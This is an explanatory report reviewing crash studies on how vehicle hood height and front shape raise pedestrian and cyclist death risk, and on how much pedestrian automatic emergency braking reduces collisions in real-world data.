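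Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026) simulated 306 crashes between 34 vehicle fronts and pedestrians of three sizes, at 30, 40 and 50 km/h (*Effect of medium and tall hood leading edge vehicle front-end characteristics*). The results suggest that chest and abdomen injuries are worst when the front edge of the hood is level with the middle of the pedestrian's breastbone or up to 15 cm below it. Rounder and softer edges caused less injury, so carmakers could reduce some of the harm without lowering the hood.

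In the 243 simulations of *Effects of Vehicle Speed, Category, and Front-End Design on Full-Body Injury Risks*, an average-sized man's body often wrapped around the fronts of SUVs and trucks instead of being thrown forward. Speed predicted injury better than any dimension of the vehicle.

A car's weight has little effect on the speed a person gains when hit. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 40 km/h hits a 75 kg person, and the two move on together. Conservation of momentum gives them a shared speed of 40 × 1,500/1,575, or 38.1 km/h. If the car weighs twice as much, 3,000 kg, the shared speed is 39.0 km/h, less than 1 km/h higher.

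Heavier vehicles kill a larger share of the people they hit, but they also tend to be taller, and separating the effects of weight and height requires a statistical model. A Californian study of vehicle weight did not attempt this. Glantz (2026), who has written two statistics textbooks, told state officials that the study's caution about causation was misleading because the researchers had never run the analysis.

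### Front shape and the risk of death

In *The association between passenger-vehicle front-end profiles and pedestrian injury severity* (2024), Hu, Monfort and Cicchino of IIHS used police records of 17,897 crashes in seven American states, each involving one passenger vehicle and one pedestrian. They measured the vehicles' front ends from side-view photographs, covering 2,958 combinations of model and year.

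They then estimated how the odds of death differed between shapes. The odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. When deaths are fairly rare, the percentage change in the odds is close to the percentage change in risk.

| Front of the vehicle | Odds of death, compared with a low, sloped front |
|---|---|
| Tall (hood height over 102 cm) and blunt | 43.6% higher |
| Tall and sloped | 45.4% higher |
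| Medium (76 to 102 cm) and blunt | 25.6% higher |
| Medium and sloped | no clear difference |
| Low (up to 76 cm) and blunt | no clear difference |

*The height limits and the last two rows come from the preliminary results that IIHS sent to NHTSA.*

Hoods sloping at 15 degrees or less raised the odds by a further 25.1%. Hood length and windscreen angle made no clear difference.

The comparison adjusts for the age and sex of the driver and the pedestrian, the light, the weather, the speed limit and whether the vehicle was turning. It excludes pedestrians under 16 and, according to Claims Journal (2025), vehicles with pedestrian AEB. Excluding those vehicles keeps automatic braking from making some shapes look safer, but it also removes many of the newest vehicles.

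On these figures, a hood over a metre high is dangerous whether or not the front slopes, while at medium heights the danger depends on the slope. The finding for medium heights is plausible, but the estimates are imprecise. The preliminary results imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 82% for tall, blunt fronts and 3% to 106% for tall, sloped ones. A slope may well help on a tall vehicle too, and the study could easily have missed that effect.

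Speed limit and lighting mattered far more than vehicle shape. In the same preliminary results, the odds of death were seven times as high on roads with limits of 40 to 50 mph as on those with limits of 25 mph or less, and 3.5 times as high in the dark as in daylight.

In *The Effect of Front-end Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk* (2024), Tyndall, an economist at the University of Hawaii, treated height as a continuous measure. The data covered 3,375 crashes from a national sample for 2016 to 2021, in which 308 pedestrians died. An extra 10 cm of front-end height raised a pedestrian's risk of death by 22%, with a confidence interval of about 11% to 34%.

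Tyndall took vehicle dimensions from a Canadian government database that doesn't record hood height, which IIHS measures, so he used the height of the base of the front side window instead. By that measure, the average car is 106 cm high and the average pickup 136 cm.

Weight also predicted death when Tyndall tested it alone, with 6.6% more risk for every extra 100 kg. But when one model included weight, height and type of vehicle, only height still had a clear effect. This fits the momentum calculation above.

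The study's main weakness is missing data. Tyndall began with 13,783 crashes and dropped three-quarters of them, largely because the police had not recorded the vehicle's model or speed. In the remaining crashes, 9.1% of pedestrians died, compared with 6.7% in the full sample.

The result for compact SUVs also depends heavily on the statistical adjustment. Compact SUVs killed 8.8% of the people they hit, and cars killed 8.5%. After Tyndall adjusted for speed and other circumstances, compact SUVs appeared 63% more deadly than cars. Full-size SUVs appeared 99% more deadly after adjustment, and their unadjusted death rate of 12.4% was already much higher than that of cars.

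### Height and speed together

Police estimates of speed are often guesses. Monfort and Mueller had better information, but on only 202 crashes. Investigators had reconstructed the impact speeds from evidence at the scene, computer simulations and, in some cases, the vehicles' data recorders. The injury data came from medical records. Severe crashes were overrepresented in the databases, so the researchers weighted the results to match national figures.

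For a pedestrian of average age, they estimated the chance of a serious or fatal injury as 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where

*z* = −0.460 + 0.091*S* + 0.039*H* + 0.002*SH*

Here *S* is the impact speed minus 42.79 km/h, and *H* is the hood height minus 85.25 cm. The last term makes height matter more as speed rises. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024) gives a broken bone that sticks out through the skin as an example of a serious injury.

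| Impact speed | Chance of serious or fatal injury, median car (75 cm) | Median pickup (109 cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 15% | 21% |
| 40 km/h | 26% | 52% |
| 50 km/h | 41% | 81% |
| 60 km/h | 59% | 95% |

*Calculated from the published formula.*

At 24 km/h the risk is about 10% for both the car and the pickup, but by 40 km/h the pickup's risk is double the car's.

The table's estimates are less precise than they look. The sample contained only 18 pickups, and the evidence that height and speed reinforce each other is barely statistically significant. At the average impact speed, the estimated risk of death was 2.7% with the median car's height and 12% with the median pickup's, but so few crashes were informative that the confidence interval includes no effect. There was also no sign that height made extra speed more deadly.

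Tyndall found nearly the reverse, with a clear effect on deaths and none on how badly survivors were hurt. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Tyndall relied on police officers' crude grading of injuries, and comparing only survivors leaves out the people whom tall vehicles hurt most.

Monfort and Mueller also compared their injury risk curves with German ones. American pedestrians faced the same risk of injury at speeds 20% to 40% lower. Cars made up 87% of the vehicles in the German data, and when they recalculated the American risk for a vehicle with the median car's hood height, the curve came close to the German one. Taller vehicles are therefore a good explanation for the gap, although differences in how investigators chose and reconstructed crashes could also have contributed.

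### Smaller effects in Europe

Vias, a Belgian road safety institute, estimated that a pedestrian or cyclist hit by a car with a 90 cm hood had a 30% greater risk of fatal injury than one hit by a car with an 80 cm hood, according to ETSC's *SUVs and pickups make the roads less safe for car occupants*. Pickups raised the risk of death by almost 200%, road.cc reported. The 80 cm and 90 cm hoods are both well under a metre high, which suggests that height matters among ordinary cars too. In Tyndall's data, too, risk rose by 40% for every extra 10 cm among cars alone.

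British estimates for adults are much lower. Goodman, Edwards and Laverty (2025), in *Do Sports Utility Vehicles (SUVs) Cause More Severe Injuries to Pedestrians*, used police records from 2004 to 2023 and looked up each vehicle's dimensions. Being hit by an SUV raised an adult pedestrian's or cyclist's odds of death by 14% (interval 2% to 28%). They also found that injuries became steadily worse as vehicles became taller and heavier, while length made little difference. *Comparing pedestrian safety between electric and internal combustion engine vehicles*, which analysed British pedestrian casualties from 2019 to 2022, implies that a large SUV raises the odds of a serious or fatal injury by about 16%.

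Frazier and Flanders (2025) found the same split between America and elsewhere in their review for NHTSA, *Review of Literature Addressing Effects of Pedestrian Safety-Related Test Requirements*, which covered 79 sources published between 2011 and 2022. Many American studies found that SUVs, pickups and vans injured pedestrians more severely than cars did, but results from other countries were more mixed. They suggest this is partly because SUVs elsewhere tend to be compact and pickups are less common.

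That explanation is convincing because "SUV" is a marketing term with no agreed legal definition, as the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) acknowledges in describing its own research. The label covers both a small family car with raised suspension and a vehicle with a hood at chest height. A study that groups them together will find a small effect where most SUVs are small, so it is better to measure height.

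### Children and cyclists

A five-year-old is about 110 cm tall, with a centre of gravity a little over 60 cm from the ground. Even an ordinary car hits the child above the centre of gravity, and an SUV may hit the chest or head. The review for NHTSA also cites simulations in which vehicles with taller fronts caused worse head injuries when the person then hit the ground, particularly for children.

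*Do sports utility vehicles (SUVs) and light truck vehicles (LTVs)* (Robinson, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) combined earlier studies of pedestrians and cyclists. SUVs and other light trucks, including pickups and vans, raised the odds of death by 44% overall. A news report on the study, *Young children 'twice as likely to die if hit by SUV'* (Carey, 2025), gives the increase as 82% for children and 130% for children under 10. The data covered more than 680,000 collisions over 35 years.

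In the British records, children under 10 hit by an SUV had about three times the odds of death of those hit by a car. The interval runs from 1.9 to 5.0 times, so the odds are clearly higher, but how much higher is uncertain. Tyndall estimates that the risk for American children rises 81% for every extra 10 cm of front-end height, but this is based on 411 crashes, and the increase could plausibly be from about 20% to 170%. IIHS left children out of its studies of front shape and of speed, so its figures probably understate the danger of tall vehicles to the population as a whole.

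There is less evidence on cyclists. Tyndall found 3,239 crashes between one vehicle and one cyclist, but only 61 deaths. A light truck was 99% more likely than a car to kill the cyclist it hit. Each extra 10 cm of height raised the risk of death by 25.5%, roughly the same as for pedestrians, but with so few deaths this could have been chance. The Belgian and British studies combine cyclists with pedestrians, which makes the samples larger but could hide a difference between the two groups.

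A case-by-case review of cyclist deaths, *Safe system approach to preventing cyclist fatalities*, found that light trucks or SUVs were involved in 34 of 82 fatal collisions with motor vehicles (41%). We can't tell whether that share is high without knowing how common these vehicles were on the same roads. The review also found that vehicles had run over 60% of the child cyclists who died, and that all of those children were six or younger.

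### Whether drivers and roads explain the results

Pickup buyers may drive differently from small-car buyers, and on different roads. In Tyndall's full sample, men were driving in 89% of the pickup crashes and 69% of all crashes. Pickups are also more common in rural areas, where traffic is faster and hospitals are further away.

The studies adjust for the driver's sex and for conditions such as the speed limit, but Hu, Monfort and Cicchino had no record of how fast each vehicle was going. On the German risk curve from the first section, a 4 km/h increase in impact speed raises the odds of death by about 44%, which is as large as the effect they found for tall, blunt fronts. If drivers of tall vehicles hit people 4 km/h faster on average, the difference in speed might explain the whole effect.

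The available evidence suggests that tall vehicles hit people at lower speeds than cars do. In Tyndall's data, the average speed was 21.1 mph in crashes involving light trucks and 23.5 mph in those involving cars, a difference of 2.4 mph (almost 4 km/h). These are police estimates, but unless they are badly biased, the lack of speed data has made tall vehicles look safer than they are.

Police records could understate the danger of tall vehicles in another way. If a low car knocks someone over and leaves only a bruise, nobody may call the police. A taller vehicle might break the person's hip in the same collision, and the police would then record a non-fatal crash. These extra non-fatal crashes lower the share of tall vehicles' recorded crashes that are fatal.

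Driving style also doesn't easily explain why tall vehicles injure the chest with their grilles while low ones injure the head with their windscreens, even if aggressive drivers hit people faster. The evidence that height causes some of the harm is strong, but how much it causes is much less certain. The best British estimate for adults is a third of the 44% in the combined studies.

### Blind zones and turning crashes

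All these comparisons cover only people who were hit, but a vehicle's shape could also affect the chance of hitting someone, because tall hoods and thick pillars block the driver's view. In six top-selling American models, the area drivers could see within 10 metres in front of them shrank by as much as 58% between 1997 and 2023, according to IIHS, which developed the measuring technique.

A-pillars, the posts on either side of the windscreen, can hide a whole person. In a left turn, the blind zone behind the driver's-side pillar moves across the crosswalk at about walking pace, so it can keep hiding the same pedestrian. *Vehicle blind zones and pedestrian safety at intersections* (Jagtap and Jermakian, 2025) simulated this with the blind zones of 20 vehicles. Pedestrians approaching from behind the driver's pillar stayed hidden for an average of 1.7 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for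 those approaching from the passenger's side. A car turning at 20 km/h travels more than 9 metres in 1.7 seconds.

Hu and Cicchino (2026), in *Effects of driver direct visibility in passenger vehicles*, then checked crash records from seven states. Nobody knows how often each model passes pedestrians, so they used the number of pedestrians it hit while going straight as a stand-in. If a model hits unusually many people while turning left compared with the number it hits while going straight, the cause is probably something about left turns. The analysis covered nearly 4,500 crashes, according to a release reposted by Kids and Car Safety, a charity.

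Large blind zones on the driver's side raised the odds of a left-turn crash by 75%, and medium ones by 62%, compared with small ones. Hoods that hid more than 9 metres of the road ahead raised those odds by 35%, compared with hoods that hid 6 metres or less. Visibility had no clear link with right-turn crashes. Blind zones could also cause some crashes when the driver is going straight, so the true effect on left turns may be somewhat larger.

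Earlier IIHS research compared vehicle types rather than measured blind zones. IIHS's *SUVs, other large vehicles often hit pedestrians while turning* (2022) found that in fatal pedestrian crashes at intersections, the odds that the vehicle was turning left rather than going straight were nearly four times as high for pickups as for cars, and about twice as high for SUVs. In North Carolina records that included non-fatal crashes, pickups were only 42% more likely than cars to hit someone in a left turn, and SUVs 23% more likely. The larger figure for pickups in fatal crashes may therefore be partly because a pickup turning at low speed is more likely than a car to kill the person it hits.

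Better visibility would prevent many injuries but fewer deaths. Between 2014 and 2018, turning vehicles accounted for under 5% of deaths in single-vehicle, single-pedestrian crashes (about 900 of nearly 20,000).

The same study found that, away from intersections in North Carolina, pickups were 80% more likely than cars to hit someone walking or running along the road. Blind zones are a less obvious cause of these crashes. Pickups and people walking on roads without sidewalks are both more common in rural areas, and the study's simple urban/rural adjustment may not fully account for this.

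### What a height limit might save

Tyndall estimated the effect of limiting front-end height to 1.25 metres, again measured at the base of the window. The limit would affect large pickups such as the Ford F-150, which averages 1.39 metres, but not the Honda CR-V, a compact SUV. Vehicles above the limit killed an estimated 2,126 pedestrians in 2021 and exceeded it by an average of 12 cm. Tyndall calculated that lowering them to the limit would have prevented 509 of those deaths (24%), or 7% of all pedestrian deaths that year. A limit of 1.1 metres would have saved 1,350 lives.

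The speeds in the crash data suggest that drivers of lower vehicles might drive faster. If they did, the 1.25-metre limit would save only 293 lives.

Even without that adjustment, 509 is probably too high. In Tyndall's model, lowering a vehicle's front end by 12 cm cuts the odds of death by 21%, but this reduces the probability of death by less when death is already likely. A 50% chance of dying, for example, would fall to 44%, a cut of only 12%. Many fatal crashes happen at speeds where few people would survive being hit by any vehicle. Saving several hundred lives a year is believable, but it would take decades to reach that number as older vehicles wore out.

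Buyers seem unlikely to choose vehicles with lower hoods on their own, because the danger is to other people. In a British study described by Swansea University (2026), telling drivers about the risks to pedestrians and cyclists did not persuade them to choose a smaller car.

### How much of the American rise larger vehicles explain

Pedestrian deaths in the United States rose from about 4,300 in 2010 to 7,388 in 2021. Tyndall estimated that replacing every light truck with a car would have prevented 1,179 of the deaths in 2021 (16%), or 749 (10%) if the drivers had driven faster after switching. These percentages are not shares of the increase since 2010, because Americans already drove many light trucks that year.

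SUVs went from 19% of registered passenger vehicles in 2010 to 35% in 2023, according to Monfort and Mueller. By a rough calculation, this shift of 16 percentage points would raise deaths by at most 11% if each additional SUV replaced a car and was 68% more likely to kill a person it hit, which is Tyndall's figure for light trucks in general. Based on the 2010 total, that is about 470 deaths a year, or 15% of the rise.

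The preprint *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) instead gave SUV shares of 30% and 57%. With those shares, SUVs would explain about a quarter of the rise.

This calculation ignores the fact that vehicles of each type have also grown. In Tyndall's sample, the median front-end height of vehicles that hit pedestrians rose by 6 cm between 2016 and 2021. If every extra 10 cm raises deaths by 22%, that would raise them by about 13%, more than half of the increase over those five years. But most vehicles stay on the road for well over a decade, so 6 cm is a surprisingly large change in five years, and some of it may be sampling error.

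Other evidence suggests that vehicle design plays a smaller role. Monfort and Mueller expected impacts at a given speed to be deadlier than in the 1990s, when the crashes in Tefft's study took place, but they found that the risk of death was similar at high speeds and lower at moderate ones. They note that Tefft's sample contained more pickups than theirs, as well as some cargo vans, so the two are not fully comparable.

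SUVs have spread in Europe too, and now make up two in three new cars sold in the UK, according to Swansea University. Yet pedestrian deaths in the EU have fallen. European SUVs are smaller, but the fall in deaths shows that a shift towards SUVs doesn't have to push deaths up when other conditions are improving.

Larger vehicles probably explain between a tenth and a quarter of the American rise, and possibly more if vehicle fronts have grown as fast as Tyndall's sample suggests. Most of the rise must have other causes. Another Claims Journal (2025) article reports that researchers also suspect higher speeds and population growth in places with poor sidewalks and crossings.

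## Crash records on automatic emergency braking

Cars with pedestrian AEB hit about 10% to 25% fewer pedestrians on real roads than cars without it, although a good system stops for the dummy nearly every time on a test track in daylight. Those figures come mainly from police records, and researchers have also used hospital records and insurance claims.

### How induced exposure works

Police records cover only cars that crashed. Nobody knows how far cars with and without AEB drove or how many pedestrians they passed, so researchers can't directly compare how many pedestrians each group hit per mile. Induced exposure instead uses a type of crash that AEB can't affect to estimate how much each group drove. Most studies use crashes in which another vehicle runs into the back of the car. A forward-facing camera shouldn't change how often that happens, so if one group of cars is hit from behind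 twice as often as another, it has probably done about twice as much driving in traffic.

In *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash*, Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025) applied the method to Swedish injury crashes between 2012 and 2022. All the cars were from model years 2012 to 2022, and the researchers used registration numbers to find out which had AEB.

| | Pedestrians hit | Times hit from behind | Pedestrians hit per 100 times hit from behind |
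|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with pedestrian AEB | 438 | 1,361 | 32 |
| Cars without it | 1,690 | 4,206 | 40 |

Dividing the first ratio by the second gives an odds ratio:

(438/1,361) / (1,690/4,206) = 0.80

Cars with pedestrian AEB therefore hit 20% fewer pedestrians than expected, give or take about 10 percentage points. That margin is based on the standard error of the log odds ratio, which is √(1/438 + 1/1,361 + 1/1,690 + 1/4,206), or 0.062. The smallest count, the 438 pedestrians, contributes more than half of the variance.

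The method gives the wrong estimate if AEB changes how often a car is hit from behind. American carmakers have warned that a car braking sharply by itself might surprise the driver following it. If AEB made these rear-end crashes 5% more common, the true reduction in pedestrian collisions would be 16% rather than the estimated 20%.

Rear-end crashes also tend to happen on faster roads than pedestrian collisions do. In the Swedish data, 63% of them were on roads with limits of 60 km/h or more, compared with 9% of pedestrian collisions. If cars with AEB spent more time on motorways, they would get hit from behind more often without meeting more pedestrians, and AEB would seem more effective than it is. But the reduction is still 20% on roads with limits up to 50 km/h, so this probably doesn't distort the result much.

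A bigger weakness is that Amin and colleagues didn't adjust for the driver or the age of the car. Cars with AEB are newer on average, and they may have better headlights or more cautious owners.

### Swedish results by light, weather and road

AEB that recognises cyclists also reduced collisions with them by 20%. The table gives the reductions in different conditions, with margins of error in percentage points.

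| Conditions | Pedestrian collisions | Cyclist collisions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% ± 10 | 20% ± 10 |
| Daylight | 20% ± 12 | 20% ± 12 |
| Darkness | 17% ± 18 | 20% ± 25 |
| Good visibility | 17% ± 12 | 20% ± 12 |
| Rain, fog or snow | 34% ± 21 | 25% ± 29 |
| Speed limit 10–50 km/h | 20% ± 13 | 18% ± 15 |
| Speed limit 60–120 km/h | 20% ± 29 | 43% ± 28 |
| Intersections | 34% ± 16 | 13% ± 18 |
| Straight roads | 11% ± 14 | 34% ± 15 |

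*From Amin and colleagues, rounded.*

Every estimate is a reduction, but most of the differences between conditions could be due to chance. The 43% reduction for cyclists on fast roads, for example, is based on only 19 collisions involving cars with AEB.

The contrast between intersections and straight roads is the hardest to dismiss. AEB seems to help pedestrians more at intersections and cyclists more on straight roads. The difference is barely statistically significant for pedestrians and just misses significance for cyclists, and one borderline result among eight such comparisons would not be surprising by chance alone. The pattern could still be real, since a cyclist riding ahead of a car stays in the camera's view longer than one crossing its path.

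### People hit despite the system

Amin and colleagues found no sign in hospital records that pedestrians hit by cars with AEB had milder injuries than those hit by cars without it. Milder injuries would be expected if AEB often slowed cars without stopping them. Of the 138 pedestrians hit by cars with AEB, 12.3% had at least one injury graded 3 or higher on a six-point medical scale, compared with 11.9% of the 562 hit by cars without it. The average risk of lasting impairment was 27% in both groups. Cyclists' injuries were also about equally severe whether or not the car had AEB.

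The researchers suggest that AEB either prevents a collision completely or doesn't brake at all. If so, it prevented a fifth of potential crashes and did nothing in the other four-fifths.

The evidence for this is limited because only 17 of the pedestrians hit by cars with AEB had injuries that serious. The system could have cut the share of serious injuries by a third without the study detecting it.

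The comparison also leaves out people whom AEB saved from injury. Suppose 12 of 100 pedestrians would be seriously injured without AEB, and the system prevents 20 of the mildest collisions. If AEB had no other effect, 12 of the remaining 80 people, or 15%, would be seriously injured. If the share stayed at 12%, AEB would also have made about two of the serious injuries milder.

Amin and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Rizzi and colleagues, which found that injuries at poorly designed pedestrian crossings were milder with AEB at speeds up to 50 km/h. It seems too early to rule out that AEB makes some collisions less severe.

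### Australia and New Zealand

Keall and Newstead (2026), in *Analysis of real word safety benefits of pedestrian autonomous emergency braking (PAEB)*, used induced exposure to analyse injury crashes in Australia and New Zealand between 2016 and 2023. Unlike the Swedish researchers, they adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the type of vehicle, the speed limit, the weather, the time of day and the year. Cars with pedestrian AEB had 17% fewer collisions with pedestrians or cyclists (95% confidence interval 5% to 27%) than cars with no AEB. The data included too few cyclists for a separate estimate.

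Cars with AEB that couldn't recognise pedestrians had no reduction. These cars also tend to be newer than cars with no AEB. If newer cars or more careful owners explained the benefit, it should have appeared in this group too.

The same result eases the worry about rear-end crashes. Ordinary AEB brakes for other cars in traffic, where a following driver is most likely to hit the braking car from behind. If this had happened often, the method would have overestimated how much cars with ordinary AEB were driven, and they would have seemed to hit fewer pedestrians.

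Keall and Newstead also found 11% fewer collisions with motorcycles among cars with pedestrian AEB, though the interval runs from 0% to 21%.

### American studies

*Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) compared cars of the same model and year with and without pedestrian AEB. This was possible because AEB was still optional on many models from 2017 to 2020. The study analyzed police records from 18 states in two ways. The first was induced exposure. The second divided the number of pedestrian crashes by the number of years the cars were insured, so it didn't depend on rear-end crashes.

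Before adjustment, cars with AEB had 24 pedestrian crashes per 100,000 insured years, 42% lower than the rate of 42 for cars without it. Adjusting for the model, state, year, headlights and driver reduced the difference to 27%, so more than a third of the apparent benefit came from factors other than AEB.

Induced exposure, which has different weaknesses from the other method, gave a very similar reduction of 25%. For crashes that injured a pedestrian, the two methods gave reductions of 30% and 29%.

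Cicchino found no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads at night, at speed limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, or when the car was turning. *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), by IIHS and its sister organisation for insurance research, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), includes the full study. AEB reduced pedestrian crashes by 34% when the car wasn't turning. The estimate for turning cars was a 10% increase, but the confidence interval easily included no effect.

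Carmakers may design their systems not to brake in a turn, because it is hard to judge whether a driver who is steering has seen the pedestrian. This is compatible with the Swedish result for intersections, because many cars there are going straight.

On fast roads, AEB was associated with an estimated 32% increase in pedestrian crashes, but the estimate was too imprecise to show that AEB worked worse there than on slower roads. When Cicchino left out unlit roads at night, fast roads and turning cars, the reduction in all pedestrian crashes rose to between 45% and 49%.

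A newer and much larger study found a smaller benefit. PARTS, a partnership in which NHTSA and carmakers pool data, published *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* in 2025. The study combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police records from 16 states. Vehicles with pedestrian AEB had 8.5% fewer injury crashes with people outside vehicles.

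| Study | People hit | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues, Sweden | Pedestrians | 20% | 10% to 30% |
| Keall and Newstead, Australia and New Zealand | Pedestrians and cyclists | 17% | 5% to 27% |
| Cicchino, US, per insured year | Pedestrians | 27% | 14% to 38% |
| Cicchino, US, induced exposure | Pedestrians | 25% | 5% to 41% |
| PARTS, US | Pedestrians, cyclists and others | 8.5% | 3.6% to 13.2% |

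In the same study, AEB cut the rate at which vehicles rear-ended another vehicle by 49%, so the method can detect large effects.

Part of the gap with Cicchino's estimate may come from cyclists, whom many older systems can't recognise. If cyclists made up 40% of the people hit and AEB did nothing for them, a 14% reduction for pedestrians would be about 8.5% overall. PARTS also subtracted an estimate of how much safer newer vehicles are for other reasons. This correction is sensible, but if it were too large, it would understate AEB's benefit.

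The lower figure deserves a good deal of weight because the study included over 17,000 collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and others, while Cicchino had 1,483 pedestrian crashes. But Cicchino's comparison is better controlled because it compares cars of the same model. Most of the evidence fits a benefit of 10% to 20% across the mix of systems on the road in those years.

All these studies record whether a car left the factory with AEB, but not whether the driver had switched it off. They therefore estimate the benefit of fitting AEB, which is lower than the benefit of having it switched on.

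### Insurance claims

Insurers hear about some crashes that the police never record. American claims data don't directly record whether a car hit a pedestrian, so HLDI looked for claims for injury to another person that had no accompanying claim for vehicle damage, which usually means the person was on foot. Subarus with pedestrian AEB had 35% fewer such claims than the same models without it, according to IIHS and HLDI.

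Police records show a similar reduction for Subaru. In Cicchino's data, Subarus with AEB had 29% fewer pedestrian crashes per insured year, before any adjustment. Subaru's system may be better than average, though. Studies of General Motors and Toyota vehicles found reductions of 14% and 16% in police-reported pedestrian crashes, and Swedish insurance claims showed a 21% reduction for Volvos. None of those three results was statistically significant.

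HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* covers newer cars but provides little evidence about pedestrians. Mazdas with only basic AEB had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 9% fewer for injuries to other people, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The injury claims include those from people in other cars. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports reductions of up to 39% for cars with more features. But the fullest package combines pedestrian detection with automatic high beams, lane-keeping and several other systems, according to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features*, so these figures don't show how much of the reduction came from pedestrian detection.

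### The dispute about darkness

Findings on whether AEB works at night seem to conflict. Cicchino found no benefit on unlit roads. Kullgren, Amin and Tingvall (2023), in *Effects on crash risk of automatic emergency braking systems*, found no clear benefit in darkness in Sweden, but two years later they estimated a 17% reduction. Keall and Newstead estimated a larger benefit at night than by day. PARTS found no clear difference, though its strict statistical test could have missed a real one.

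Much of this disagreement comes from how the researchers define darkness. Cicchino's finding of no benefit applies only to roads without street lights. Cicchino grouped lit streets at night with dawn and dusk, and in those conditions AEB reduced pedestrian crashes by 33%, about the same as in daylight. The 2025 Swedish study has only two categories, daylight and darkness, which together cover all but one of the pedestrians. Its dark crashes must therefore include many on lit streets. Averaging Cicchino's two results for darkness, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a reduction of about 15%, close to the Swedish 17%.

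The samples are also small. Only about 70 crashes in Cicchino's analysis happened on unlit roads at night. The estimate was a 32% increase with AEB, but the confidence interval runs from a 25% reduction to a 133% increase, so a modest benefit is possible. Still, the difference from daylight was large enough to be hard to attribute to chance. The Swedish interval for darkness also only just includes no effect.

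Better systems may explain some of the rest. Cicchino's crash data end in 2020, while the Australasian data run to 2023. AAA found a large improvement between 2019 and 2025 models in track tests at night, but few of the cars in these crash records were as new as the 2025 models. When IIHS introduced its night test in August 2022, only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and more than half earned a basic score or no credit, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022). PARTS found a somewhat larger benefit among vehicles from 2020 onwards, but the difference could have been due to chance.

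Better headlights could also make AEB look more effective at night than it is. In the study of General Motors vehicles, automatic high beams cut night-time crashes with animals, pedestrians and cyclists by 26%, and carmakers often sell them in the same package as AEB. Cicchino adjusted for headlight quality, but neither the Swedish nor the Australasian researchers list headlights among their adjustments. The larger night-time benefit in Australia and New Zealand may therefore come partly from better headlights.

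Pedestrian AEB probably works about as well on lit streets at night as it does by day. None of these studies has shown a benefit on unlit roads, and it is still unknown whether the newest systems provide one.

### Why forecasts were so much higher

In 2019, Haus, Sherony and Gabler estimated that pedestrian AEB could cut pedestrians' risk of death by 84% to 87%. They simulated how real American crashes would have gone if the cars had braked automatically. These figures are for their best system, which began braking 1.5 seconds before impact with no delay.

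Those assumptions matter a great deal. Suppose a car with deceleration *a* triggers its brakes when the time to collision is *T* seconds, and the brakes take effect *L* seconds later. It stops in time if its speed is below 2*a*(*T* − *L*). With braking at 8 m/s², a car can stop from speeds up to 86 km/h if *T* is 1.5 seconds and there is no delay, but only up to 40 km/h if *T* is one second and the delay is 0.3 seconds.

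Haus (2021), in *Effectiveness of Automatic Emergency Braking for Protection of Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, found that most pedestrians and cyclists were visible for at least one second before the crash. Even an idealised automatic braking system couldn't prevent every collision, because some people came out from behind obstructions or moved unpredictably.

The forecast is for deaths, while the crash records mostly count collisions, so the two could differ and both be right. A system that slowed every car to a survivable speed would save many lives while preventing few collisions. If automatic braking worked this way, serious injuries should have fallen much more than collisions did, but in PARTS's data they fell by only 10%, with an upper limit of 18%.

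Difficult conditions explain more of the gap. Cicchino's estimate of the reduction in pedestrian crashes nearly doubled when she excluded crashes on unlit roads, on fast roads and involving turning cars. But even in the easier conditions, about half of the expected pedestrian crashes happened.

If AEB prevented 85% of collisions when it was on, about three-quarters of drivers would have to switch it off for the overall reduction to be only 20%, so switching it off can't explain much of the gap.

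Amin and colleagues suggest that carmakers may have made their systems too cautious about braking, to avoid stopping for pedestrians who were never in danger. Drivers may also steer or accelerate just before a crash in ways that the software doesn't handle well. Both ideas fit the evidence that AEB often fails to brake. Police records can't show which is right because they don't include what the system did in the last seconds, so researchers would need the cars' own data.

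The forecast is best read as an estimate of what a nearly perfect system could do. Cars from the late 2010s and early 2020s had much worse systems, so their crash records don't rule out a larger benefit in future.

### From crashes to deaths

A 20% reduction in pedestrian crashes doesn't imply a 20% reduction in deaths, because fatal crashes tend to happen in different conditions. In 2020, 36% of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happened on unlit roads in the dark, compared with 14% of all pedestrian crashes, according to IIHS and HLDI. If AEB prevented a third of pedestrian crashes in other conditions and none on unlit roads in the dark, it would prevent about 29% of all pedestrian crashes but only 21% of fatal ones.

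Higher speeds make the difference larger. In 2019, 48% of American pedestrian deaths happened on unlit roads in the dark, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or both. Even if AEB prevented half of the other deaths, the total would fall by only about a quarter.

Deaths could also fall by more than crashes. If a car brakes from 60 to 37 km/h before hitting a pedestrian, police still record a crash, but the pedestrian is much more likely to survive. Estimating the net result of these opposing effects requires data on deaths.

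None of these studies reliably estimates the effect on deaths alone. Their closest measure combines deaths with serious injuries, and most of the people counted survive. Cicchino's two methods gave reductions of 21% and 3% in this category, but both confidence intervals included zero. PARTS found a 10% reduction, with a confidence interval of 1.5% to 17.8%, but had too few deaths to analyse them separately.

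A study would need roughly 3,800 pedestrian deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in deaths, if a quarter of them involved vehicles with AEB. PARTS had 5,491 fatal and serious crashes combined. The United States has about 7,000 pedestrian deaths a year, so a national study is feasible, and PARTS plans to use the federal database of fatal crashes. PARTS will need a different measure of exposure, because that database leaves out the non-fatal rear-end crashes that its current method depends on.

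Comparisons will also get harder because nearly all new American passenger vehicles now have some form of AEB. Researchers will increasingly have to compare better systems to worse ones, rather than cars with AEB to cars without it.

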